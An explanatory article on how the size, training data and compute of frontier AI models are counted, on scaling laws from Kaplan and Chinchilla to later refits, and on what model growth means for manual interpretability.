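# The growth of frontier AI models and their training data, and what it means for manual interpretability

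## Parameters, training examples and compute: what is counted and how

Frontier AI models are the largest and most capable of their time. Nearly all of them are neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on a very large number of adjustable values set by training rather than on rules written by a programmer. Over two decades, the largest networks have grown from millions of these values to trillions, and their training text has grown to tens of trillions of words and word fragments. This growth matters to researchers who examine a model's internal parts by hand, because a larger model may contain more to explain. It is reported in several units that are easy to confuse, and different sources can give two or three different sizes for the same model.

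### Neural networks, training and loss

A neural network is a stack of layers, each made up of simple units called neurons. A neuron multiplies each number it receives from the previous layer by a weight, adds up the results and one more number, called the bias, and passes the sum through a fixed function. The output goes to the next layer. The weights and biases are the network's parameters. For example, a layer of two neurons that receives three numbers has six weights and two biases, or eight parameters. *Records*, the field guide to the research group Epoch AI's public database of AI models, defines parameters the same way.

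Training sets the parameters, which start at random values. Software runs examples through the network, measures how far the output is from the right answer, and shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. It repeats these steps many thousands of times. In a system that sorts photographs, a training example is one photograph with its label. A language model has to predict how a text continues, so any text already contains the right answers and needs no labels. Developers don't choose the final parameter values. Emmanuel Ameisen, who studies the insides of models at the AI company Anthropic, said on the podcast O'Reilly's *Generative AI in the Real World* that models are "almost grown", and that it is unclear to the people who trained a model how it does its tasks.

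Language models process text as tokens. Software splits the text into these tokens, each of which may be a word, part of a word, a single character or a punctuation mark. OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens* gives the rule of thumb that one token of English is about four characters, or three quarters of a word. The ratio varies with the language and the software. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) reports 16.2 billion words and 22.9 billion tokens for one collection of web pages, or 0.71 words per token.

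Loss is the average error of a model's predictions on text it has not seen, and lower is better. The usual measure for language models is cross-entropy, which is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token that came next, averaged over all the tokens in a test text. A probability of 1 gives a loss of 0, 0.5 gives 0.69, and 0.01 gives 4.6. Kaplan and colleagues kept 660 million tokens out of training for this test, since a model can do well on its training text by memorising it.

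### The parameter count of a transformer

Most large language models are transformers, a type of network that Google researchers introduced in 2017. A transformer represents each token as a list of numbers, and the length of that list is the model's width. Every layer has an attention block, which moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward block, which works on each token separately.

The parameters sit in rectangular tables of weights, or matrices. In the standard design the attention block has four matrices, each with width × width entries, which makes 4 × width². The feed-forward block has one matrix that expands the list to four times its length and another that shrinks it back, which makes 8 × width². Each layer thus has about 12 × width² parameters, and for the whole model:

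parameters ≈ 12 × layers × width²

GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI published in 2020, is a good test of this estimate. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown et al., 2020) gives it 96 layers and a width of 12,288. The square of 12,288 is about 151 million. Twelve times that is 1.81 billion parameters per layer, or 173.9 billion for all 96 layers. The paper reports 175.0 billion in the main text and 174.6 billion in an appendix. Most of the difference is the embedding table, which stores 12,288 numbers for each of the 50,257 tokens in the vocabulary, about 0.62 billion parameters. A smaller table for the position of each token adds 0.03 billion, bringing the total to 174.6 billion.

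Doubling the number of layers doubles the parameter count, while doubling the width quadruples it. The factor of 12 holds only for the standard proportions. *LLaDA MoE v2* (2026) describes a more recent family of language models whose feed-forward blocks have three matrices instead of two. For such designs, one has to add up the parameters in each layer's matrices. Epoch AI's *Estimation* applies this method to the original 2017 transformer and gets 210 million parameters, compared with the 213 million its developers reported.

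Kaplan and colleagues left embeddings out of their parameter counts. With embeddings included, a model's performance appeared to depend on its number of layers as well as its size, but excluding them put models of different depths on nearly the same trend line. Excluding embeddings lowers GPT-3's total by less than half a percent, but it makes a larger difference for smaller models.

### Dense and mixture-of-experts models

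GPT-3 is a dense model, meaning every token passes through all the layers' weights. A mixture-of-experts model replaces the feed-forward block of a layer with many parallel blocks, called experts, and adds a small router. The router scores all the experts for each token, sends the token through the few with the highest scores, and adds up their outputs in proportion to the scores (Jha, Li and colleagues, 2026, *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity*). The size of such a model can be given as the total parameters it stores or the active parameters it uses for one token.

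Suppose a model has 2 billion parameters that every token uses, plus eight experts of 1 billion parameters each, and the router sends each token to two experts. The model has 2 + 8 = 10 billion total parameters and 2 + 2 = 4 billion active ones. In real models each layer has its own experts and router, but the sum works the same way. Mixtral 8x7B, which has a similar structure, has 47 billion total and about 13 billion active parameters, according to *Transformer-Based Language Models Across Domain Verticals* (2026).

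Newer models have more and smaller experts, so their total and active parameter counts differ more. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) documents a model with 31.7 billion total parameters, 29.8 billion of them in the experts. In each expert layer, the router picks six of 128 experts for each token, and every token also uses one additional expert. The active count is 3.31 billion under Nvidia's convention, which excludes the input embeddings, and 3.75 billion with them. The same model may therefore be described as having 3 billion, 4 billion or 32 billion parameters.

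The total parameter count determines how much memory the model needs, and the active count determines how much arithmetic each token requires, so neither is the one correct count. The choice between them makes a large difference in comparisons over time, because a trillion-parameter mixture-of-experts model may do less arithmetic per token than GPT-3 did.

### Units of data

Datasets are harder to compare than models, because there is no common unit. Epoch AI's *Epoch Database Guide*, an older manual for the people who fill in the database, sets a different unit for each kind of task:

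| Task | One unit of data |
|---|---|
| Classifying images | one image |
| Captioning images | one caption |
| Predicting text | one word |
| Translating | one word in the input language |
| Recognising speech | one word |
| Learning by trial and error, as in games | one time step |

A thumbnail and a large photograph both count as one image. An hour of speech at 150 words a minute counts as 9,000 words, although the recording contains much that the transcript leaves out. It is therefore not useful to treat three billion images and three billion words as datasets of the same size, and growth rates make sense only within one kind of data.

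Even for text, the unit is not settled. The guide counts text in words, while Our World in Data's *Data points used to train notable artificial intelligence systems*, which republishes the database's figures, mentions tokens in its explanation and words in its definition. For English, the token count is about a third higher than the word count. That difference is small compared with growth of many thousandfold, but it can distort a comparison between two models from the same year if one is counted in words and the other in tokens.

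Repetition causes larger discrepancies. Developers often run the same text through a model more than once, and one full pass through a dataset is called an epoch. Epoch AI counts each distinct data point once, regardless of the number of epochs. In Our World in Data's example, a person who studies 100 different photographs of birds has a dataset of 100, however often they look at each one. Jha and colleagues define the repetition rate as R = T / U, where T is the number of tokens the model processes in training and U is the number of unique tokens.

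The size of GPT-3's training set could be given as any of three numbers, depending on what is counted. The five text collections that Brown and colleagues assembled contain 499 billion tokens. The model was trained on 300 billion tokens, going through Wikipedia 3.4 times but through less than half of the filtered web pages. Counting repeated text only once, it saw roughly 240 billion tokens.

Repeated text teaches a model less than new text, at least after the first few passes. Jha and colleagues trained small models on a fixed total number of tokens while reducing the number of unique tokens. Eight passes over the data did little harm to dense models with 80 million parameters. Mixture-of-experts models with the same number of active parameters began to degrade at four passes and were worse than the dense models by 32. The harm rose with total parameter count, so the active count alone is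 a poor guide to how much data a model needs.

### Training compute

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model, in FLOP (floating-point operations, such as one addition or one multiplication). For language models a short rule gives a good approximation:

training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

Researchers usually estimate training compute as 6ND operations, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. On the forward pass, when the model makes its prediction, the computer multiplies a number by the parameter and adds the result to a running sum, which is two operations. The backward pass, which works out the corrections, takes about four more. The computer has to calculate how the error depends on each parameter and on each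 neuron's output, which it needs to carry the correction back to the previous layer.

For GPT-3 the rule gives 6 × 174.6 billion × 300 billion = 3.14 × 10²³ FLOP, the figure that Brown and colleagues report. The hypothetical mixture-of-experts model above, trained on a trillion tokens, would need 6 × 4 billion × 1 trillion = 2.4 × 10²² FLOP, compared with 6 × 10²² FLOP for a dense model of the same total size. D counts every token processed, including repeats, so anyone starting from a count of unique tokens has to multiply it by the number of epochs.

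Llama 2 70B, which Meta released in 2023, provides a check on the rule. It has 70 billion parameters and Meta trained it on 2 trillion tokens, so the rule gives 8.4 × 10²³ FLOP. Epoch AI also estimated the compute from the 1.72 million chip-hours that Meta reported, assuming that the chips ran at 40% of their top speed. That gave 7.7 × 10²³ FLOP, which is within 10% of the rule's figure.

The rule leaves out the computation that attention blocks use to compare tokens with one another, which grows with the length of text the model handles at once. By Kaplan and colleagues' formula, this adds about 1.4% for GPT-3, which had a limit of 2,048 tokens. For a model of the same width with a limit of 100,000 tokens, it would add about two thirds. Partly for this reason, *LLaDA MoE v2* keeps the attention term in its compute formula and bases its scaling analysis on computation per token rather than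 parameter counts.

### Epoch AI's model database

Estimates of growth depend on which models are included. By November 2026, Epoch AI's database had 3,731 entries going back to the 1950s. It gave a parameter count for 64% of them and training compute for 38%. Epoch AI's *Inclusion* requires reliable documents showing that a model exists and is relevant to machine learning. The model must also have a learning component and have been trained.

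A narrower group of 1,128 models counts as notable. A model qualifies if it meets any one of these criteria:

- more than 5,000 citations
- a training cost above $1 million in 2023 dollars, or above 1% of the cost of the most expensive model to date, whichever is greater
- more than a million monthly users
- the best performance of its time on a recognised test
- historical significance, or comparable importance in the judgement of Epoch AI's staff

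Epoch AI's pages differ on some criteria. The database's front page sets the citation threshold at 1,000 and defines frontier models as those in the top ten by training compute at release, while the field guide uses the top five. When a developer releases several sizes of a model, the database favours the one that took the most compute to train. Trends in the database therefore describe prominent, mostly large models rather than typical ones. Coverage before 2010 is thin, with only 215 models from that period as of June 2026.

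Each entry also has a confidence grade. Epoch AI expects the true value to lie, nine times out of ten, within a factor of 3 of the recorded figure for entries graded "confident", 10 for "likely" and 31 for "speculative".

### Growth factors and doubling times

Some authors give growth as a yearly factor and others as a doubling time. If a quantity grows by a factor g each year, then:

doubling time in months = 12 × ln 2 / ln g ≈ 8.3 / ln g

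Growth by a factor of 1.5 a year means a doubling every 20.5 months, a factor of 3 every 7.6 months, and a factor of 4 every 6 months. A third convention is orders of magnitude (factors of ten) per year. Half an order of magnitude a year is a factor of about 3.2, or a doubling every 7.2 months.

The yearly growth factor between two models is the nth root of the later size divided by the earlier size, where n is the number of years between them. Growth from 1 billion to 1 trillion parameters in ten years is a factor of 1,000, whose tenth root is about 2, so the size roughly doubled every year. This calculation assumes steady growth, and the result can vary considerably depending on which two models are chosen, so a line fitted through many models is safer.

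### Manual interpretability and model size

In manual interpretability, people examine a model's internal parts to explain what those parts compute. A researcher picks out a part, forms a hypothesis about its role, and tests the hypothesis, for instance by switching the part off to see whether the model's behaviour changes. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, call these steps decomposition, description and validation.

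Larger models might be harder to interpret by hand simply because people have limited time. OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (2023) says that inspecting neurons by hand is hard to apply to networks with tens or hundreds of billions of parameters. But a model has far fewer neurons to inspect than parameters, and the number of neurons can grow more slowly. A standard transformer has 4 × layers × width neurons in its feed-forward blocks. The largest version of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, has 48 layers and a width of 1,600, which gives 307,200 neurons. GPT-3 has about 4.7 million neurons, roughly 15 times as many, and about 118 times as many parameters.

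Neurons may not be the right parts to count, either. Sharkey and colleagues review evidence that a single neuron often responds to several kinds of thing, which has led researchers to look for other ways to divide up a network. The number of parts a person would have to explain therefore depends on the method of division as well as the size of the model.

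## How error falls as models and datasets grow: the scaling laws

A scaling law is a formula that predicts a model's loss from its parameter count, number of training tokens or training compute. Researchers fit the formula to many small models and then use it to forecast the loss of a large one. A developer can usually afford only one training run at the largest size, so it uses these forecasts to choose between a larger model and more training text.

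### Power laws in four fields

Most scaling laws are power laws. If the error is proportional to 1/D^0.1, where D is the amount of training data, every doubling of the data multiplies the error by 1/2^0.1, or about 0.93. Going from one million examples to two million therefore cuts the error by about 7%, and so does going from one trillion to two trillion. On a graph with logarithmic axes, the relation is a straight line whose steepness is the exponent, here 0.1.

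Hestness, Narang and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*, looked for this pattern in machine translation, language modelling, image classification and speech recognition. The team, at the Chinese company Baidu, cut each training set into subsets, each about twice as large as the one before, and searched for the model size that did best on each subset. The work took roughly 50 years of processor time. Error followed a power law in all four fields, but the exponents differed widely:

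| Task | Exponent | Fall in error when the data doubles |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting the next word | 0.066 | 4% |
| Translating German to English | 0.128 | 8% |
| Transcribing speech | 0.299 | 19% |
| Classifying images | 0.309 | 19% |

Earlier theory had predicted exponents of 0.5 or 1, but the measured exponents were much smaller, so real networks gain much less from extra data than predicted. At the exponent measured for word prediction, halving the loss would take about 39,000 times as much text. Hestness and colleagues also compared quite different network designs on the same task and found that a better design lowered the error at every dataset size but left the exponent almost unchanged.

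The straight line holds only over a middle range of dataset sizes. With fewer than about 25 images per class, the image classifiers did no better than guessing. With enough data, the error must level off at a floor, because some examples are mislabeled and some outcomes are unpredictable. None of the four practical tasks had reached that floor in 2017.

### The 2020 laws for transformers

Kaplan and colleagues extended the method to transformers, and to parameters and compute as well as data. Their models had between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters, not counting embeddings, and their datasets had between 22 million and 23 billion tokens. They fitted a separate law for each quantity, on the condition that the other two were not holding the model back. With L for loss, N for parameters, D for tokens and C for compute in FLOP, the laws are:

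- L = (8.8 × 10¹³ / N)^0.076
- L = (5.4 × 10¹³ / D)^0.095
- L = (2.7 × 10²⁸ / C)^0.050

The loss falls by 16% with ten times the parameters, 20% with ten times the tokens, and 11% with ten times the compute. A model with 1.5 billion parameters and plenty of training text should have a loss of about 2.3. The large constants depend on how the software splits text into tokens and have no deeper meaning.

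A model's shape mattered far less than its size. A network with 6 layers and a width of 4,288 came within 3% of the loss of one with 48 layers and a width of 1,600.

The result with the greatest practical effect was a rule for dividing a larger compute budget between model size and training data. Kaplan and colleagues found that the best number of parameters grows as compute to the power 0.73 and the number of tokens as compute to the power 0.27. A developer with ten times the compute should therefore train a model about 5.4 times larger on only 1.9 times as much text. They favored larger models because these learn more from each token. Training a very large model and stopping early, with the loss still about 10% above its final value, was more efficient than training a smaller model until it stopped improving.

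"Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" also noted that its laws could not all hold indefinitely. If data grows as slowly with compute as the paper recommends, the law for compute eventually predicts a lower loss than the law for data allows. The two predictions meet at roughly a trillion parameters, a trillion tokens and 8.6 × 10²³ FLOP, give or take a factor of ten. In January 2020 that point seemed many orders of magnitude away, but later that year GPT-3's training compute came within a factor of three of it.

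### The Chinchilla experiments

Most developers followed the advice to put extra compute into parameters. GPT-3 trained on 1.7 tokens per parameter. Gopher, a 280-billion-parameter model that DeepMind described in 2021, trained on 1.1, and the 530-billion-parameter MT-NLG on 0.5. All three models trained on about 300 billion tokens, although the largest had three times as many parameters as the smallest.

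Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, tested the advice at DeepMind. They trained more than 400 models with 70 million to 16 billion parameters on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens, and estimated the best division of compute by three methods:

- **Training curves.** They trained each size of model for four different lengths of time. At each of 1,500 levels of compute, they noted which run had the lowest loss.
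- **Fixed budgets.** They chose nine compute budgets, from 6 × 10¹⁸ to 3 × 10²¹ FLOP, and spent each one on models of many sizes. A model that is too small lacks capacity, and one that is too large sees too few tokens before the budget runs out. A graph of loss against size therefore has the shape of a valley, with the best size at the bottom.
- **A fitted formula.** They fitted a single equation to the final losses of all the runs.

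The three methods gave similar exponents, all far from those of 2020:

| Method | Exponent for parameters | Exponent for tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Training curves | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Fixed budgets | 0.49 | 0.51 |
| Fitted formula | 0.46 | 0.54 |
| Kaplan and colleagues | 0.73 | 0.27 |

With exponents of 0.50, a hundredfold increase in compute should go into ten times as many parameters and ten times as many tokens. The 2020 exponents would give 29 times the parameters and 3.5 times the tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues repeated the fixed-budget method on two other datasets and found parameter exponents of 0.50 for web text and 0.53 for code.

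To test the result at full scale, the researchers estimated the best model size for Gopher's compute, and their estimates ranged from 40 to 70 billion parameters. They chose the upper end and trained Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. On MMLU, a set of exam-style questions in 57 subjects, Chinchilla answered 67.6% correctly and Gopher 60.0%. On 62 tasks from BIG-bench, another collection, Chinchilla averaged 65.1% and Gopher 54.4%. Chinchilla also took less compute to run because it was a quarter of Gopher's size.

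The comparison was imperfect because Chinchilla was also trained with a newer optimiser (the algorithm that adjusts the parameters) and a more precise copy of the weights, which together improved a smaller test model. A second experiment avoided this problem. DeepMind trained two models with the same proportions, using 10²¹ FLOP for each. One had 4.74 billion parameters, close to the size that the 2020 law recommends, and the other had 2.80 billion, close to DeepMind's own estimate. The smaller model ended with the lower loss. These results are good evidence that the models of 2020 and 2021 were too large for their data. The exact size of the best model is less certain, because DeepMind had only two comparable runs at large scale.

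### Calculating the compute-optimal size

The formula that Hoffmann and colleagues fitted, now usually called the Chinchilla law, is:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

The published constants are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. E is the loss that would remain with an unlimited model and unlimited text, because nobody can predict language perfectly. A/N^α is the extra loss from using a finite number of parameters, N, and B/D^β is the extra loss from training on a finite number of tokens, D. The formula assumes that nearly all the text is new to the model.

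Training compute is about 6ND, so a fixed budget C leaves only one free choice. Once the developer has picked N, the number of tokens is D = C/(6N). Putting this into the formula gives:

L = E + A/N^α + B × (6N/C)^β

As N grows, the middle term falls and the last term rises. The loss is lowest where the two changes cancel, which is where the derivative with respect to N is zero:

αA/N^α = βB/D^β

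At this point, 1% more parameters would lower the loss by as much as 1% more tokens. Solving for N and D gives:

- N = G × (C/6)^(β/(α+β))
- D = (1/G) × (C/6)^(α/(α+β))
- G = (αA/(βB))^(1/(α+β))

If α and β are equal, N and D both grow as the square root of compute, so the number of tokens per parameter is the same at every scale. The best number of tokens per parameter rises with compute if α is larger than β, and falls if α is smaller.

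Most people use a simpler rule of 20 tokens per parameter. It comes from the estimates by the training-curve method, which recommend 20.2 billion tokens for a model with 1 billion parameters and 21.2 trillion for one with 1 trillion. With D = 20N, the compute is C = 6 × N × 20N = 120N², so:

N = √(C/120)

For a budget of 5.8 × 10²³ FLOP, close to Gopher's, C/120 is 4.8 × 10²¹. Its square root gives 70 billion parameters, and 20 times that gives 1.4 trillion tokens, the same as Chinchilla. For 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, C/120 is 4.2 × 10²⁴, which gives about 2 trillion parameters and 41 trillion tokens. The second budget is about 860 times the first, so parameters and tokens each grow by the square root of 860, or about 29 times.

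The choice of exponents makes a large difference when extrapolating this far. If we scale up from Chinchilla using the 2020 exponents, the same budget of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP would train a model with nearly 10 trillion parameters on about 9 trillion tokens.

### Why the 2020 and 2022 results differed

Hoffmann and colleagues attributed their disagreement with Kaplan and colleagues to the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the parameters. Developers usually lower it gradually over a training run. Kaplan and colleagues had used one long schedule for every run, so the shorter runs stopped before the rate had come down and ended with higher losses than necessary. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives a similar explanation, attributing the 2020 result to extrapolation from the early part of training. Two later groups tested the learning-rate explanation and found that it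 accounted for little of the difference.

Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, traced most of the gap to embeddings, which the 2020 parameter counts leave out and the 2022 counts include. They estimated that embeddings make up half of all parameters in a model with about 20 million, but less than 5% in a model with a billion. As small models grow, the share of embeddings shrinks, so the count without embeddings rises faster than the total. When Pearce and Song removed embeddings from the Chinchilla law and fitted a new power law over the range of sizes used in 2020, the exponent rose from about 0.50 to between 0.74 and 0.78, close to the 0.73 of 2020. They then trained five very small models, the largest with 4.6 million parameters, and found an exponent of 0.49 when they counted embeddings and 0.74 when they didn't.

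Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, worked from the other end. They reproduced the 2020 set-up with models of 5 million to 901 million parameters and then changed it one step at a time. On one of their two datasets, the results were:

| Set-up | Exponent for parameters | Best tokens per parameter, lowest to highest |
|---|---|---|
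| Reproduction of the 2020 method | 0.84 | 8 to 1,536 |
| Also counting the compute of the last layer | 0.71 | 9 to 232 |
| Also shortening the warm-up | 0.60 | 7 to 50 |
| Also matching the learning-rate schedule to each run | 0.57 | 10 to 39 |
| Tuning the optimiser for each size, with a constant learning rate | 0.50 | 14 to 16 |

The last layer turns the model's internal numbers into a probability for each token in the vocabulary. Leaving it out understated the compute by about 10% for the larger models and about 90% for the smallest. During the warm-up at the start of training, the learning rate rises from near zero. In 2020 the warm-up lasted 1.57 billion tokens in every run, more than the smallest models should have seen in total. Those models had to train for longer than was efficient to get through it, so small models appeared to need many tokens and large ones few. The final step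 corrected the batch size (the number of tokens the model processes between adjustments), which had also been too large for small models.

The two explanations are largely compatible. Both involve the large matrices that link the model to its vocabulary, which make up a large share of a model only when it is small. Kaplan and colleagues first measured an exponent of 0.88, then corrected it to 0.73 to allow for the batch size. Pearce and Song explain the corrected figure, while Porian and colleagues explain the original one, which takes an extra step. Both groups end up near 0.50, but with models of less than a billion parameters. Their work shows why the 2020 exponent was too high, but does not establish whether 0.50 holds for models a thousand times larger.

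### The corrected constants

The 2022 results were also inconsistent with one another. For Gopher's compute, the training-curve and fixed-budget methods both gave an optimal size of roughly 70 billion parameters, but the constants in the fitted formula gave 40 billion, which implies a smaller model than Chinchilla trained on more text.

In *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues at Epoch AI found that the constants were wrong. They did not have the original data, so they recovered it from a graph in the 2022 paper, where each dot's position gave a model's size and compute and its colour gave the loss. They fitted the same formula to 240 of these points and found two mistakes in the published version.

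The first problem was rounding β from 0.2849 to 0.28, which raises the data term by about 13% for a typical dataset of 100 billion tokens. The second was in the fitting program, which averaged the errors over all the runs instead of adding them up. The resulting numbers were so small that the program stopped before it had found the best fit, as one of the 2022 paper's lead authors confirmed. The early stop also explained a suspiciously narrow margin of error. Hoffmann and colleagues gave the exponent for parameters as between 0.454 and 0.455, a precision that would have required about 600,000 training runs.

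The table compares the constants, with the compute-optimal sizes that follow from them by the equations above:

| | 2022, as printed | 2022, before rounding | 2024 refit |
|---|---|---|---|
| E | 1.69 | 1.6934 | 1.8172 |
| A | 406.4 | 406.4 | 482.01 |
| α | 0.34 | 0.3392 | 0.3478 |
| B | 410.7 | 410.7 | 2,085.43 |
| β | 0.28 | 0.2849 | 0.3658 |
| Best N and D for 5.76 × 10²³ FLOP | 32 billion, 3.0 trillion | 40 billion, 2.4 trillion | 72 billion, 1.3 trillion |
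| Best N and D for 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 0.7 trillion, 122 trillion | 0.9 trillion, 94 trillion | 2.3 trillion, 36 trillion |

The refit agrees with the other two methods and with the rule of 20. It also shows that Gopher was trained on too little data for its size. By the refitted formula, Gopher's limited size added 0.050 to its loss and its limited data added 0.132. For Chinchilla, they added 0.081 and 0.075, which is close to the balance the formula requires. The predicted total losses are 2.000 for Gopher and 1.974 for Chinchilla.

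Even the corrected law is imprecise at the largest scales. Besiroglu and colleagues found that their fit is consistent with 4 to 40 tokens per parameter for models trained with 10²⁶ FLOP or more. For a budget of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, the best model could have 4.6 trillion parameters and be trained on 18 trillion tokens, or have 1.4 trillion parameters and be trained on 58 trillion tokens.

### What the law implies at the current growth in compute

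The training compute of frontier language models has grown by a factor of 5 a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (updated November 2026). If developers had followed the rule of 20 throughout, parameters and tokens would each have grown by a factor of √5, or about 2.2, every year. Each would have doubled roughly every ten months and grown by a factor of 56 in five years. Under the 2020 exponents, parameters would have grown by a factor of 3.2 a year and tokens by a factor of 1.5.

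The loss falls much more slowly. In the refitted formula, the part of the loss above the floor E is proportional to compute to the power −0.178, so five times the compute removes about a quarter of it. Starting from Chinchilla's loss of 1.97, that would bring the total down to 1.93, a drop of 2%. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that with such small exponents, even large increases in compute reduce the loss only modestly.

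The exponent for compute looks smaller in the 2020 paper, at 0.050 to 0.057, mainly because that law has no floor. Pearce and Song showed this by generating data from the Chinchilla law and fitting it without the floor or the embeddings, using only small models. The resulting exponent was close to the 2020 one. Exponents from different papers are therefore comparable only if the formulas have the same form.

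### How the ratio depends on the data

A scaling law holds only for the kind of model and data it was fitted to. *Not-Just-Scaling Laws* (2025) notes that researchers normally keep the architecture and training data constant when they fit one, and that changing either can change the coefficients. The number of tokens per parameter is especially sensitive to such changes.

Better data seems to lower the best ratio of training tokens to parameters. Besiroglu and colleagues cite work by the Chinese developer DeepSeek that found this. In *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025), the best ratio was around 10 to 12 tokens per parameter on two large collections of filtered web text, and it did not change noticeably with compute or with the method of selecting documents. At 11 tokens per parameter, a budget of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP would call for about 2.8 trillion parameters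 and 30 trillion tokens, compared with 2 trillion and 41 trillion under the rule of 20 tokens per parameter.

The optimal ratio of data to parameters also depends on the unit of measurement, since software can split the same text into more or fewer tokens. *Compute Optimal Tokenization* (2026) therefore fits the optimum in bytes of text per parameter and treats average token length as a separate variable. For data other than ordinary text, the ratio may not be constant. It fell steadily as compute grew in *Unveiling Scaling Behaviors in Molecular Language Models* (2026), which covers models that read chemical structures written as text. Those models were tiny, trained with at most 10¹⁸ FLOP.

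Some researchers are trying to derive the exponents instead of measuring them. *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026) predicts the exponent for data from two properties of the text. One is how quickly the next token becomes easier to predict as the model sees more preceding text. The other is how quickly the statistical link between two tokens weakens as they get further apart. Small transformers trained on Wikipedia articles followed the predicted curve. If the result holds for large models, the exponent for data depends mostly on the text, which would explain why Hestness and colleagues found such different exponents in different fields.

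*Neural Scaling Universality* (2026) goes further and proposes that α and β are both 1/3 for all such models. The loss above the floor would then fall in inverse proportion to compute raised to the power 1/6 (0.167), close to the refit's 0.178. The best number of tokens per parameter would be the same at every scale, equal to (B/A)³. Raising B/A by 10% would raise this number by 33%, so modest differences in data or architecture could produce the spread between 10 and 20 tokens per parameter without any change in the exponents.

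### Whether better optimisers change the exponents

AdamW has been the standard optimiser for most of the period covered by these laws, but a newer one, Muon, reaches the same loss with less compute. If Muon lowers the curve of loss against compute without changing its slope, it saves the same proportion of compute at every scale. If it also makes the curve steeper, the saving grows with the model, and forecasts based on AdamW underestimate how well future models will perform.

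The evidence conflicts on how much compute Muon and similar optimisers save. *Improving Neural Network Training by Decoupling the Magnitude and Direction* (2026) reports a compute exponent of about 0.05 for each of three optimisers. Muon needed 1.55 times less compute than AdamW, and a modified version needed 2.01 times less. When training compute grows fivefold each year, a 1.55-fold saving equals a little over three months of growth. *On the Optimizer Dependence of Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) collects conflicting earlier results. In one, Muon and similar optimisers cut compute by a factor of about 1.4. In another, Muon matched AdamW with 52% of the compute at frontier scale. In a third, the advantage shrank as models grew, to 1.1 times at 1.2 billion parameters.

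The constants in a fitted law are unstable. In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (2025), separate fits of the Chinchilla formula gave α = 0.16 and β = 0.28 for AdamW, and α = 0.19 and β = 0.21 for Muon. By the equations above, the best number of parameters would then grow as compute to the power 0.64 with AdamW and 0.53 with Muon. The fits also predict that Muon becomes worse than AdamW at 7 billion parameters, a size several times larger than the models used in the fits. These differences may come as much from the fitting as from the optimisers. *Towards Robust Scaling Laws for Optimizers* (2026) proposes fitting the exponents once on a reference optimiser and allowing only the scale factors to vary. This gives steadier results, but it assumes that the exponents are the same for all optimisers, so it cannot test whether they are.

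### Predictions far beyond the tested range

In the Chinchilla law, the numbers of parameters and tokens contribute separately to the loss, so adding a trillion tokens lowers the loss by the same amount whether the model has one billion parameters or one trillion. Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues at Meta tested this assumption in *Skaling* (2026) on two sets of training runs, with 404 and 134 combinations of model size and data. They found that increasing both together lowers the loss by more than the sum of the separate effects. The Chinchilla law was accurate when model size and data were balanced, but off by several percent for small models with a lot of data and large models with little.

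Their replacement adds one exponent, k, which links the two terms:

L = E + (A/N^α + B/D^β)^k

With k = 1, this is the Chinchilla law. On the smaller set, the new formula cut the average error for the largest models from 5.2% to 0.7%. On the larger set, it cut the error only from 2.5% to 2.3%. The equations for the best N and D keep the same form, but the fitted constants differ, and at frontier levels of compute the best number of tokens per parameter differs between the two laws by a factor of 100. Videau and colleagues report that their law follows the measured trend more closely. However, the largest runs in the smaller set used about 10²² FLOP, and the frontier level of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP is 50,000 times more.

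Many published laws were fitted to data that cannot support such forecasts. If every model in a study is trained on the same number of tokens per parameter, model size N and dataset size D rise together, and the fit cannot separate their effects. *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* (2026) proposes a test for whether a study varies this ratio enough, and 13 of 24 published designs fail it.

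Hoffmann and colleagues also found that their best model sizes did not lie on a perfectly straight line. The line bent at high compute, which suggested that the best models there would be even smaller than a straight line predicts. Equal growth of parameters and tokens is therefore well supported within the tested range, but the figure of 41 trillion tokens for 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP is only a rough guide. The rule of 20 also ignores the compute needed to run the model afterwards, because it only minimises loss for a given amount of training compute.

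### Abilities and other things the laws do not predict

Scaling laws predict a model's average loss over all the tokens in a test text. The trend in this average is similar across different kinds of text. When Kaplan and colleagues tested their models on books and Wikipedia instead of the web pages they had trained on, the loss was slightly higher but fell in parallel with the loss on web pages as the models grew. Particular abilities are harder to predict. In the same paper, they warn that smooth improvement in loss may hide sudden changes in what a model can do, just as smooth economic growth doesn't reveal the specific inventions behind it.

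Averaging explains much of this. Suppose a skill matters for one token in 10,000, and a model's probability for the right token in those places rises from 1% to 50%. The loss on those tokens falls by 3.9, but the average loss over the whole text falls by only 0.0004. The predicted difference in loss between Gopher and Chinchilla is about 65 times larger. A model could therefore gain or lose such a skill without visibly changing its scaling curve.

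Chinchilla's test results show that a lower loss can have uneven effects. On the MMLU questions, it beat Gopher by 14 percentage points in anatomy and 8 in high school mathematics, but it scored 5 points lower in college mathematics and also did worse in econometrics, formal logic and moral scenarios. The formula can't be used to predict which subjects will improve.

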